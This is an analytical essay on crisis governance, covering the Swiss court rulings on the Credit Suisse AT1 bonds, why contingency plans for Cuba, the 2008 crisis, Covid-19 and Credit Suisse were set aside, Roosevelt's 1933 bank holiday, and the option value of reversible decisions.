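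CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) goes through the reasoning in detail. Two facts from the weekend itself counted against the authorities:

- At 4.24 p.m. on 19 March, Credit Suisse had written in an email that the bonds' terms did not allow cancellation.
- The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, had called the merger a commercial transaction at that evening's press conference, and the court reasoned that a commercial transaction did not justify emergency law.

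The judges also objected that the Federal Council had left the decision to FINMA, when the constitution required the Council itself to decide whether the emergency justified the step.

The commentary calls this reasoning formalistic. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements on paper, but customers had lost confidence in it, and a bank that keeps losing deposits will eventually lose capital too. The cancelled bonds and a state guarantee of 9 billion francs gave UBS a cushion of about 25 billion. Without the cancellation, UBS might have walked away, or taxpayers would have had to guarantee more. This is a strong argument that the step was useful, but it does not show that the Federal Council had the power to take it. The objection about FINMA looks weaker, because in normal times FINMA decides whether to cancel such bonds.

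The ruling did not restore the bonds, and FINMA (2025) said it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. The other cases are on hold until that court decides, according to the Federal Administrative Court's *Suspension of AT1 cases* (2025). Even if the bondholders finally win, they might receive much less than 16.5 billion francs, because before the weekend the bonds were trading at about 30 per cent of their face value, or roughly 5 billion in total.

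In related cases the Supreme Court has mostly sided with the authorities. In October 2025 it rejected a former shareholder's claim for compensation. In its reasons, published in September 2026, it accepted that the conditions for emergency law had been met in March 2023, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026). In March 2026 it refused to let three bondholders see files on FINMA's discussions with UBS, as Bloomberg Law's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026) reports. In October 2026 it upheld the finance ministry's order to cancel senior managers' bonuses. La Télé's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse comme légale* (2026) says the court found a sufficient legal basis for the order in Article 10a of the Banking Act.

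The bonus ruling may not predict how the court will decide the bond case. A lower court had ruled that the government could suspend the bonuses but not cancel them, and the Supreme Court said the lower court had read the statute too narrowly, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). If the judges read the other banking statutes as broadly, FINMA could win. But Article 10a was an ordinary law specifically about bonuses, passed by parliament before the crisis, whereas Article 5a was only a few hours old when the bonds were cancelled. The bond appeal was still pending in late October 2026, more than three and a half years after the cancellation.

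### Correction after the crisis

In the first days of a crisis, governments mostly stretch old statutes because there is rarely time to pass new ones. Roosevelt closed the banks in 1933 under a law from 1917. In September 2008 the Treasury guaranteed money market funds, where savers and companies keep spare cash, using a fund that Congress had set up in 1934 to steady the dollar's exchange rate. New laws passed in a crisis tend to be broad, since their drafters don't yet know what powers they will need. TARP gave the Treasury wide discretion over what to buy, and the 2001 Authorization gave the president wide discretion over whom to fight. Of the two, only TARP included an expiry date, which applied to its power to make new purchases.

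Courts usually rule too late to undo the decision. They can still award money, as the Credit Suisse bondholders hope, or clarify the limits on officials' powers for next time. Legislatures can change the rules faster. In 2010 Congress cut TARP from $700 billion to $475 billion. In September 2020, after members of his own party revolted, Hancock promised that Parliament would vote on important national restrictions in advance wherever possible. On the day of the court's decision, Switzerland published new rules on FINMA's power to cancel bonds. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) reports that these rules put AT1 holders ahead of shareholders.

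Some corrections also take away powers that officials may need again. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has needed the treasury secretary's approval to lend under Section 13(3), and it can lend only through programmes open to a broad group of firms. It may not lend to insolvent borrowers or design a programme to save a single company from bankruptcy. The Bear Stearns and AIG loans would now be illegal. A firm like Lehman could still borrow from a general facility, but only if it was solvent. Ball and his critics disagree about whether Lehman was, and officials would have to judge a similar firm's solvency over a weekend to know whether they could lawfully lend to it.

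Congress can also lift a restriction in the next crisis. The TARP law banned the Treasury from using the 1934 fund to guarantee money market funds again. In March 2020, when investors were pulling out of those funds at the start of the pandemic, Congress suspended the ban until the end of the year.

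## Whether plans written in advance were used

Governments write many contingency plans, which set out what to do if a given event occurs. In the cases below, officials rarely followed one from start to finish. More often, they set the plan aside, or used one part of it, such as a draft law, and improvised the rest.

### War plans for Cuba

By October 1962 the American armed forces had detailed plans for attacking Cuba. Operation Plan 312 covered air strikes, and plans 314 and 316 covered an invasion, with 316 meant for shorter notice. On 2 October, two weeks before Kennedy learned of the missiles, McNamara sent the Joint Chiefs a list of six events that might require military action, including evidence of Soviet offensive weapons on the island.

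On 23 August, Bundy signed a memorandum asking the Defense Department to compare ways of eliminating nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and suggesting a pinpoint attack, a broader attack on military targets and an outright invasion. He later wrote that, as far as he could remember, nobody in September had considered what to do if Moscow disregarded Kennedy's warnings. The New York Review of Books quotes him calling this "a failure of foresight", which meant that Kennedy began "almost from a standing start". Given the August memorandum, Bundy was being unfair to the Pentagon, and even to himself.

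These were almost the same options that Kennedy listed on 16 October. Officials had prepared to use force, but had no plan for pressuring Khrushchev without attacking. The existing plans may well have narrowed the first day's discussion. Kennedy never carried them out, because he feared where an attack would lead. But the forces they called for assembled during the blockade and made his threats more believable. Khrushchev was no better prepared, since he had no plan for the Americans discovering the missiles early.

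### Break the Glass

In April 2008, a month after the Bear Stearns rescue, Treasury officials Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel wrote a short memo known as "Break the Glass". They assumed that mortgage losses might leave the whole banking system short of capital. They mainly proposed asking Congress for $500 billion to buy mortgage securities from banks, largely through auctions. They also described alternatives, including insuring the securities, refinancing home loans and buying shares in the banks.

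The Treasury did not ask for the money that spring, because officials doubted that Congress would agree before the crisis got much worse. The memorandum dealt with the banking system as a whole, so it was little help the weekend Lehman failed. A few days later, Paulson took up its main proposal and raised the sum to $700 billion. He later bought shares in banks instead, which was one of the memorandum's alternatives.

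The plan shaped the request to Congress, but it also led officials to try the slower option first. Comparing the alternatives in April probably made it easier to change course in October. When Kashkari took charge of TARP, he already knew the arguments for each option.

### Britain's influenza strategy

Britain's only national plan for a pandemic dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the plan assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5 per cent of those people would die. In a country of 67 million, that means 837,500 deaths. The plan described containing a new virus as almost certainly impossible and did not count on local measures to buy time. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on voluntary compliance.

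Ministers seem to have followed this strategy's central idea until the middle of March 2020 and then dropped it. In early March the government was still trying to flatten a single wave, an approach that rested on the same belief that nobody could stop the virus. Matt Hancock told the Inquiry that the government had abandoned the strategy because it was "woefully inadequate", and the Inquiry agrees that ministers abandoned it instead of adapting it. The strategy had no guidance on when to impose a lockdown, so officials had to work that out during the emergency.

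Hancock thought that planning to cope with a disaster instead of preventing one was a much bigger error than planning for the wrong disease, which many people blame for the failure. The projected death tolls support his view. The strategy's worst case involved more deaths than the 510,000 that Imperial College projected for an unchecked epidemic. When deaths on that scale were about to happen, ministers would not accept a toll that planners had accepted on paper.

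Britain had a programme for rare and dangerous infections, separate from its pandemic strategy, that used testing, contact tracing and isolation. It could handle a few hundred cases at most. Nobody had connected the two, and neither was suited to Covid-19.

### Exercise Cygnus and its unfinished lessons

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. It began in the seventh week of the imagined outbreak, so participants could not practise stopping the virus early. The exercise found that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. It also found that participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Those memories were a poor guide because swine flu had been fairly mild.

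In February 2017 a committee chaired by Theresa May, then prime minister, agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, along with "more radical measures" against transmission. A new board took charge of the follow-up, but its April work plan included neither. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while officials were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were incomplete. The Inquiry thinks the board would have missed its deadline even without the Brexit work.

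The Cygnus exercise had also led to warnings about pressure on social care. *Local government pandemic planning criticised by Covid Inquiry* (Ford, 2026) reports that the Inquiry later found that poor local planning contributed to the pandemic's devastating effect on adult social care. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, had taken part in the exercise.

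The board did finish a draft pandemic bill, and in March 2020 ministers used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Act. The Brexit preparations helped too. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, told the Inquiry that they had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. He had reason to defend the decision to put Brexit first, but the Inquiry also heard that the preparations had improved officials' knowledge of supply chains and increased stocks of critical medicines.

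### The American playbook and Crimson Contagion

In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, staff at the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of dangerous diseases, including new coronaviruses. For each stage of an outbreak, it listed questions that officials should ask and the agencies that should answer them. One early question was whether health workers had enough protective equipment.

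President Obama's staff passed the pandemic playbook on to President Trump's. When *Politico* published it in March 2020, officials said it was dated and newer policies had replaced it. The playbook suited the pandemic fairly well, so it was neglected more because of who had written it and who was now in office than because of its content. But following it might not have changed much, because it was a list of questions and did not provide masks or tests.

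Trump's health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. The exercise showed that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. The draft report came out in October, about three months before the first confirmed American case of Covid-19, which left enough time to settle who was in charge but not to build factories.

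The US government adapted one existing plan, a 2018 pandemic plan, into a Covid-19 response plan that it issued on 13 March 2020. Trump declared a national emergency the same day, so the response plan came too late to guide the first weeks.

### The resolution plan for Credit Suisse

After 2008, regulators made large banks prepare for resolution, which means restructuring or closing a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, planned to use a "bail-in" if Credit Suisse failed. Shareholders would lose their stakes, and tens of billions of francs of bonds would become shares. The bank would then open the following Monday with more capital and new owners.

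Officials consulted this plan but did not use it. FINMA had updated it over the winter, and it was one of the options ready on the weekend of 19 March 2023. Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said a few days later that using it would probably have caused an international financial crisis. No government had tried a bail-in on a bank of that size, and the losses would have fallen on bondholders around the world. UBS was also willing to buy the bank, which gave officials an alternative that looked safer.

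The plan was also a poor fit because a bail-in replaces lost capital, while Credit Suisse's immediate problem was that customers were withdrawing their money. More capital might have reassured them, or news of the bail-in might have frightened away those who remained. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, concluded that October that resolution had been a workable alternative. Nobody can prove that, because it depends on how customers would have behaved on the Monday.

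### Why officials set plans aside

Three common explanations for why a plan fails are that it was written for a different event, that its users did not know or trust it, and that it called for sacrifices leaders refused to make. The table applies these explanations to the five plans.

| Plan | Written for another event? | Known and trusted? | Costs refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack plans for Cuba | No | Known, and trusted by the Joint Chiefs more than by Kennedy | Yes, the risk of a wider war |
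| Break the Glass | No, though it did not cover a single failing firm | Yes | In April, but not after Lehman failed |
| British influenza strategy | Partly | Known, but little consulted in Cygnus | Yes, the expected deaths |
| American playbook | No | No | Unclear, since officials never got that far |
| Credit Suisse resolution plan | Partly | Known, but not trusted | Yes, the risk of a wider panic |

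The first explanation is the easiest for officials to give, because nobody can foresee every event, but it doesn't fully account for any of the five cases. The explanation that leaders refused to accept what the plan required fits more of them. In principle, planners could discover such a refusal in advance by asking leaders whether they would really carry out the plan.

Leaders may not know in advance which measures they would accept. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, told the Inquiry that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one. Break the Glass also shows that politicians may accept in September what they would have rejected in April. Planners therefore have some reason to keep unpopular options on file.

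### Plans that reassure

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues in *Mission Improbable* (1999) that some plans exist mainly to persuade people that an organisation can control something it can't. He calls them "fantasy documents". One of his examples is the oil industry's plan for spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, which covered a spill of 200,000 barrels. When the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 260,000 barrels there in 1989, the main response barge was out of service, and crews recovered only a small part of the oil.

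Parts of the British story fit this argument. Hancock said he was reassured to learn that a board was dealing with the lessons of Cygnus. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become an end in themselves. In the United States, the White House cited Crimson Contagion in May 2020 as evidence that it had prepared. But the reports on both exercises were critical, and neither government published its report before the pandemic, so the reports can't have been written to calm the public.

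It is fairer to judge a plan by whether the planners had relevant experience than by whether it failed, because any failed plan can look like a fantasy afterwards. This test is close to Clarke's own reasoning. The Credit Suisse plan does badly on it because nobody had tried anything like that plan before. The American playbook does better because the people who wrote it had just worked through an Ebola epidemic.

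The usual reply to Clarke is that planning trains people even if they never use the document. President Eisenhower said in 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything". Kashkari's role in TARP and the redeployed Brexit staff both support this view. But the training is lost when people leave, as happened in Washington when the administration changed in 2017. The Inquiry blames rapid turnover of ministers and officials for lost knowledge in Britain. And the participants in Cygnus who remembered swine flu had learned from a much milder pandemic.

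### What the used plans had in common

The plans that officials used contained finished work that they could adopt without accepting a whole strategy. One example was the draft pandemic bill, and another was Break the Glass, which had already compared a set of options. The 1933 bank holiday likewise drew on drafts left by Herbert Hoover's officials, and the PATRIOT Act drew on older proposals.

After an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a disease caused by another coronavirus, South Korea went beyond written plans and built spare isolation capacity and a network of public and private laboratories. According to the Inquiry, this helped it detect and isolate Covid-19 cases quickly in January 2020.

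In most of these cases, people who knew the work well were also still nearby, which may matter most. The American playbook was finished too, and it left the main choices open, but the people who wrote it had gone. The evidence is weak, because historians are more likely to notice a draft that became law than one that was never used. A draft can also be easy to use without being good, as the later fights over the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers showed.

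### Britain's plans since the pandemic

The Inquiry wants Britain to stop relying on a single worst case. It recommends a national strategy that covers many scenarios and sets out possible responses to each, with their likely effects on health, society and the economy. It also recommends that the government reassess the strategy and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

Christopher Wormald, then the health department's most senior civil servant, drew a different lesson, telling the Inquiry, "we were overreliant on plans, period." He and Patrick Vallance preferred flexible capabilities that could be used against many diseases. Laboratories and trained staff would have helped in 2020, but to decide when to impose a lockdown, Johnson also needed options that somebody had already compared, so the Inquiry is right to ask for both.

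The UK Government (2026) published a new pandemic strategy for England on 25 March. The withdrawal notice in the UK Government's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic* shows that the 2011 strategy had remained in place until then, although ministers had abandoned it six years earlier. The new strategy explicitly does not set out how the government would respond to a pandemic, but it promises separate response plans for the five main ways diseases spread, with costs estimated in advance. In the UK Government's *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), all four nations also commit to flexible capabilities and preparing for varied scenarios.

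Two of the new promises resemble plans that officials have used before. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* announces a set of prepared options for measures in the community. Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* reports that officials will draft an All Pandemic Hazards Bill for ministers to introduce if needed.

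The UK Government (2026) also answered the Inquiry's second report that day. It has already rewritten the Amber Book, its manual for central crisis management, which now recommends one Cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations. An internal document sets out who would decide what in a pandemic. The government agreed to review the Civil Contingencies Act, and the next review is due in Parliament by March 2027.

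The UK government tested some of this work in autumn 2025 with Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. It simulated an outbreak of a new enterovirus, from a family that usually causes mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis, according to a ministerial statement to Parliament. Early findings showed that roles in decision-making were still unclear, particularly for local bodies. The government promised the full report by winter 2026, about a year after the main exercise, although the Inquiry had asked for such reports within three months. Ministers can reply that the exercise was not over, because they had planned a recovery phase for 2026.

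Progress on the recommendations is harder to judge. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marks the recommendation on simplifying emergency structures as closed, which the UK Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025) defines as fully implemented. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page says that governments will report progress every May and November, starting in November 2026. The page for the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) records a redesigned dashboard that month.

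Critics think the planning is still too narrow. The Faculty of Public Health's *FPH policy response to the DHSC Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2026* calls the strategy an important step but objects that it still focuses on particular diseases and routes of transmission. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) calls Britain's resilience plans "largely out of date" because they deal with single emergencies rather than several at once. Britain had a milder form of this problem in 2019, when preparing for one possible emergency stopped work on another.

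## The bank holiday of March 1933

Franklin Roosevelt became president on Saturday 4 March 1933 and closed every bank in the United States early on Monday. Over the next week, officials drafted an emergency law, got it through Congress, sorted thousands of banks by soundness and explained the plan on the radio. Men who had served Herbert Hoover, the president Roosevelt had defeated, did much of this work. When the first banks reopened a week after the closure, customers queued to put their money back. Historians mostly agree that the holiday ended the panic, but they disagree about why.

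### A month of runs

The panic began in Detroit, where the Union Guardian Trust Company needed a federal loan to stay open. Officials asked Henry Ford, its largest depositor, to let other creditors collect before he claimed his company's $7.5 million. According to *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* (Awalt, 1969), Ford refused, and said he would also empty his account at the city's other big banking group if the trust company closed. Awalt, who supervised national banks as acting Comptroller of the Currency, would not let Detroit's two large national banks open on those terms, because Ford would have got his money out ahead of everyone else. At about 1 a.m. on 14 February, Michigan's governor closed all the state's banks.

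Awalt had argued against a state holiday because he expected the panic to spread, and it did. Depositors elsewhere saw that a governor could lock up their savings overnight, so they withdrew while they could. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) shows that cash in circulation rose from $5.47 billion on 8 February to $7.25 billion on 8 March. By the evening of 4 March, banks were closed in 28 states and wholly or partly restricted everywhere else.

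### Two presidents and no decision

On the night of 2 March, Hoover was ready to close the banks for three days if Roosevelt promised to call Congress into session at once. Hoover's attorney general had told him that his legal authority was "a mere shoe string", so he wanted a new law to follow quickly. Roosevelt suggested instead that Hoover close the banks until noon on Saturday, when Hoover's term ended, and leave the rest to him. According to Awalt, Ogden Mills, Hoover's treasury secretary, telephoned the offers to William Woodin, who was to succeed him, in New York, and Woodin telephoned them to Roosevelt in a Washington hotel. At two in the morning Mills rang Hoover for a decision and learned that he had gone to bed.

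The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. Banks in Chicago ordered about $100 million of gold from their own Reserve Bank, mainly to stop New York from getting it. The Federal Reserve Board's letter urging Hoover to act did not arrive until about 2 a.m. on 4 March. By then officials had given up on him and were telephoning state governors. New York and Illinois agreed before dawn. Pennsylvania's governor, who was staying in Washington, did not answer his telephone or his door, so officials sent a fire engine to wake him.

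Hoover and Roosevelt each had a respectable reason to hold back. Hoover may not have had the power to act, and Roosevelt had none until he took office at noon on Saturday. The biographer Jonathan Alter, whom Silber cites, suspects that Roosevelt let matters get worse to make a more dramatic start. That is hard to prove, but on his first full day in office Roosevelt summoned Congress, which Hoover had wanted him to promise three days earlier.

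### Closing the banks under a wartime law

Roosevelt's proclamation of 6 March suspended all banking through Thursday 9 March. He cited as his authority the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which Congress had passed to control dealings with foreign countries during the First World War. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) notes that the Act seemed intended only for wartime. The passage Roosevelt quoted was also a poor fit, because it let the president regulate foreign exchange and the hoarding of gold and currency but did not mention ordinary payments by banks.

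Closing banks nationwide avoided the flaw in the state holidays, because it left no bank open for frightened depositors to run to. The orders and rules reprinted in *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents* show that the Treasury made exceptions to the closure from the start. By Tuesday banks could pay out money for food, medicine and wages, and could take new deposits into separate accounts that customers were free to draw on.

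### Hoover's men and their drafts

Roosevelt's team arrived with little planning or banking expertise of its own. Walter Wyatt, the Federal Reserve Board's chief lawyer, later said that, so far as he could tell, it had no plans about banking "whatever". Woodin had run a railway-car company, and Raymond Moley, Roosevelt's main domestic adviser, admitted to knowing even less about banks. But at one in the morning on 4 March, Woodin and Moley met in a hotel lobby, and Woodin proposed going to the Treasury to see if they could help. Dighe's *Saving Private Capitalism* follows the partnership that began that night. Arthur Ballantine, Hoover's under-secretary, stayed on and practically ran the department, and Mills kept working in the background for several days after leaving office.

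They already had several drafts to work from. The proclamation was a light revision of one written for Hoover to sign. On the afternoon of the inauguration Mills dictated an outline for reopening the banks in stages and sent it to Woodin. Awalt had kept a draft law on reorganising failed banks locked in his office because it had no chance of passing.

A large conference of bankers and officials opened on Sunday and agreed on little except the holiday itself. On Monday afternoon Mills asked Awalt whether it was making progress. Awalt said no, and Mills took a few people into his office to write a concrete plan, which they had by 2.30 the next morning. One of its main ideas came from Emanuel Goldenweiser, a Federal Reserve economist. Mills had suggested that banks use scrip, a temporary substitute for money, and Goldenweiser pointed out that the Federal Reserve could supply more currency instead.

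### The Emergency Banking Act

The drafters finished on Wednesday afternoon, and Congress passed the bill on Thursday 9 March. Dighe records that Awalt was the only witness before the Senate's banking committee. The House approved the bill by voice vote, though many members had not read it, and the Senate approved it by 73 votes to 7. Roosevelt signed it at 8.30 that evening, nine hours after it was introduced. The table lists the bill's main parts.

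| Part | What it allowed | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | The president could control banking and gold in any national emergency he declared, and banks in the Federal Reserve System could operate only as the Treasury permitted | A rewritten section of the 1917 Act |
| Title II | The Comptroller could put a conservator in charge of a weak national bank, and creditors holding 75 per cent of its debts could accept a reorganisation on behalf of all | The draft in Awalt's office |
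| Title III | Banks could raise capital by selling preferred shares to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency | A proposal that a former Republican congressman, Franklin Fort, made to Hoover in March 1932 |
| Title IV | The Reserve Banks could lend against a wider range of assets and issue notes without gold behind them | Goldenweiser's suggestion, with a currency law of 1908 as a model |

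Title I also approved everything Roosevelt had done under the 1917 Act since 4 March, and it added the missing words about payments by banks. He got his legal authority three days after using it. If Congress had refused, the banks would already have been closed, and he would have had a very weak case in court.

The Act contained little about which banks should reopen or when. Roosevelt settled that the next day with an order giving the Treasury secretary power to license each bank in the Federal Reserve System.

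### Sorting 7,000 banks in a weekend

Awalt had sent telegrams to the twelve chief national bank examiners early on Wednesday, before the bill was finished, asking for lists of their banks by six that evening. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve had to judge 5,938 national banks and about 1,000 state banks. The states had to judge roughly 11,000 others. Officials had no time for new inspections, so they worked from old reports, telephone calls and what they knew of the bankers. In Philadelphia, the head of the Reserve Bank had 800 reports to read over the weekend. Instead of reading them, he and the president of a large local bank listed the banks they thought were sound.

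Officials tended to decide doubtful cases in a bank's favour. Bank of America had 410 branches and a million depositors in California. John Calkins, who ran the San Francisco Reserve Bank, opposed its reopening based on an examiner's report from July 1932, but Awalt had a later report that showed it was solvent. Woodin telephoned Calkins and asked whether he would take responsibility for keeping the bank closed. Calkins said no, and Woodin told him the bank would open.

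Thursday's law also changed which banks counted as "sound." Awalt told the senators that 2,600 national banks could reopen without the bill and 5,000 with it. The new law gave the banks somewhere to borrow, though their loans had not improved.

*Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2023) compares officials' decisions about which banks to reopen with the banks' accounts from the previous June. Larger banks and those with more cash and capital were more likely to reopen in March. But a model using these and many other facts classified only about 76 per cent of banks correctly, compared with 69 per cent for guessing that every bank reopened. Some of the decisions it misclassified reflected error or politics, since places that had swung towards Roosevelt in 1932 saw fewer reopenings. Others reflected information that was not in the accounts. For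 example, every model in the paper predicted that the Harriman National Bank in New York would reopen early, but officials kept it closed, and a court later convicted its president of fraud.

### The radio talk and the queues

Roosevelt spoke on the radio at ten on Sunday evening, 12 March, to an estimated 60 million people. Ballantine had largely written the talk. Roosevelt began by explaining why even the soundest bank cannot repay everybody at once. He then said that banks in the twelve Federal Reserve cities would open on Monday, those in about 250 other cities on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. He said that a bank that opened later was just as safe, and that some banks would need reorganising first. He told listeners it was "safer to keep your money in a reopened bank than under the mattress".

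Silber gives the weekly figures for cash in circulation:

| Date in 1933 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 8 February | 5.47 |
| 22 February | 5.70 |
| 1 March | 6.43 |
| 8 March | 7.25 |
| 15 March | 6.98 |
| 22 March | 6.32 |
| 29 March | 6.07 |

Just over half of the extra cash was back within two weeks of the peak, and two-thirds by the end of the month.

The stock exchange reopened on 15 March, and the Dow Jones index closed 15.34 per cent above its level of 3 March. Silber checked whether so large a rise could be ordinary movement that had built up while trading was suspended. The rise equals a continuously compounded return of 14.27 per cent, which is 2.03 times the usual variation over eight trading days (2.48 per cent a day × √8). A rise that large would occur by chance a little less than one time in 20, so investors were probably reacting to news, though not only about banks.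 The *Chicago Tribune* also credited Roosevelt's bill to cut federal spending by $500 million.

### Why depositors came back

Silber thinks that only the financially naive could have believed that officials had reviewed thousands of banks in a week. In his view, people trusted the reopened banks because the government had in effect guaranteed all their deposits. The Reserve Banks could now print whatever currency a reopened bank needed, and on 11 March Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses they made by lending it. The New York Reserve Bank's minutes of 10 March mention a "large moral responsibility" to depositors, and the *New York Times* reported three days later that bankers saw a moral guarantee in the Act.

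But few Americans read the *New York Times*, as Silber concedes, and the promise to the Reserve Banks was not public. On 8 March Roosevelt had told reporters that he did not want the government to be liable for individual banks' mistakes. Bankers could therefore infer his guarantee, but most depositors could not, unless they took his radio talk as one.

Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021), in *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, give more credit to the supervisors. Examiners had known for years which banks were in trouble but had been unable to close them. When some banks stayed shut after the holiday, people had a reason to believe Roosevelt when he called the others sound. Conti-Brown and Vanatta accept much of Silber's argument about a guarantee, and their main objection is that he leaves out supervision.

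Dighe uses memoirs and newspapers rather than statistics to judge how much the review itself mattered. He agrees that it was badly flawed, but finds that even the *Wall Street Journal* and *Business Week* did not question it. If well-informed journalists took it seriously, ordinary depositors probably did too. Wyatt evidently thought it had helped that the public did not know the formula they used, since in 1944 he asked Ballantine what would have happened to public confidence if they had published it.

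The best evidence that depositors paid attention to the review comes from Jaremski and colleagues. Banks that reopened quickly gained more deposits than banks with similar published accounts that reopened a few weeks later, and the difference lasted through the decade. Depositors who believed in a full guarantee would have had little reason to care when a bank reopened. Some may have moved to whichever bank was open and stayed there, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

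Wigmore (1987), in *Was the Bank Holiday of 1933 Caused by a Run*, argues that limits on gold and foreign exchange, and the later devaluation of the dollar, did more than deposit insurance to keep the banks stable. The timing of events in the first days supports him. On 8 March the Federal Reserve threatened to publish the names of people who had withdrawn gold and not returned it, and gold began coming back before any bank had reopened or Roosevelt had spoken. That threat does not explain why people queued to deposit ordinary banknotes the following week.

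The guarantee and the review probably depended on each other. A promise to support every bank, sound or unsound, could have cost the government a fortune. Without new currency, a hurried review might not have kept the reopened banks going through the first large withdrawals. Nobody can measure how much each contributed, because both came within the same few days.

### What the holiday cost

For a week most people could not reach their savings, and many could not cash a pay cheque. Jabaily describes 28 people in a Bronx traffic court who served a day in jail rather than part with $2 to $5 in cash. In Massachusetts, banks that reopened under restrictions at first let customers withdraw only $10, for food, fuel and medicine. On 12 April, 4,215 banks holding nearly $4 billion were still closed, and many small towns had no bank for months.

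Jabaily's estimate that some 4,000 banks never reopened looks too high. Jaremski and colleagues use about the same number for banks that either closed for good or needed substantial new capital before reopening. Of the 1,417 Federal Reserve member banks still shut on 16 March, only 303 ended in receivership or liquidation. Deposits shifted away from banks that reopened late, but this had no measurable effect on how fast their local economies recovered.

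Roosevelt's assurance that every reopened bank was sound was untrue. Wyatt admitted that some insolvent banks had opened. In September Jesse Jones, the head of the RFC, told a bankers' convention that half the banks represented there were insolvent. The RFC went on to put $1.17 billion of capital into 6,105 banks, which helped make Roosevelt's assurance true.

The president's emergency powers lasted long after the banking crisis ended. Congress let the Reserve Banks lend to members that had run out of ordinary collateral only until March 1934, unless the president extended this power for up to a year. It set no expiry date for the president's powers over banking and gold, and Roosevelt used them later in 1933 to ban private ownership of gold coins and bullion. The Treasury continued to license ordinary banking until Truman declared this no longer necessary in *Amending Proclamations March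 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order*.

During the Cold War, presidents used the same section of the 1917 Act for sanctions against China, Cuba, North Korea and North Vietnam. A Senate committee investigating emergency powers in the 1970s found that Roosevelt's 1933 emergency was still legally in force. Congress restricted the section to wartime again in 1977. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury formally ended the bank holiday proclamations in December 1982.

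## Buying time and keeping decisions reversible

A decision is reversible if a government can later undo it with little loss relative to what is at stake. A reversible decision can be the right choice even when an irreversible one looks better at the time, because the government may know more later. Kennedy's quarantine of Cuba left him free to bomb the missile sites later. Economists have worked out what this freedom is worth. The Irish government gave it up in one night in 2008, and American health officials gave up much of it in 1976.

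### What a pause is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the choice between developing wilderness and preserving it. Development is irreversible, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land. A chance to learn more later is an extra reason to leave the land alone for now. Arrow and Fisher called the value of waiting "quasi-option value". The OECD explains that it arises only when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

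Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A company that can postpone building a factory should build it now only if the expected profit is large enough to make up for losing the option to wait.

Suppose a government can strike an opponent now or pause to find out whether bargaining would work. The government thinks bargaining has a 0.6 chance of working. A strike does 100 units of harm if bargaining would have worked, because the government has started an avoidable war, and 20 if it would not have. Striking now therefore does 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 units of harm on average. Pausing does 10 units of harm, but the government then strikes only if bargaining would fail, so the average total is 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 18. The pause avoids an expected 0.6 × 100 = 60 units of harm, so it is worthwhile as long as it does less harm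 than that.

That is a wide margin, but a pause can still fail in several ways. Each row of the table changes only one number in the example.

| What goes wrong | What changes | When striking now becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm grows during the wait | The pause costs more than 10 | The pause costs more than 60 |
| The opponent uses the delay to prepare | A later strike costs more than 20 | A later strike costs more than 145 |
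| The pause may reveal nothing | The government may have to strike without knowing | The chance of learning the answer is below one in six |

In a fast-growing epidemic like Britain's in March 2020, a pause can become too expensive within days.

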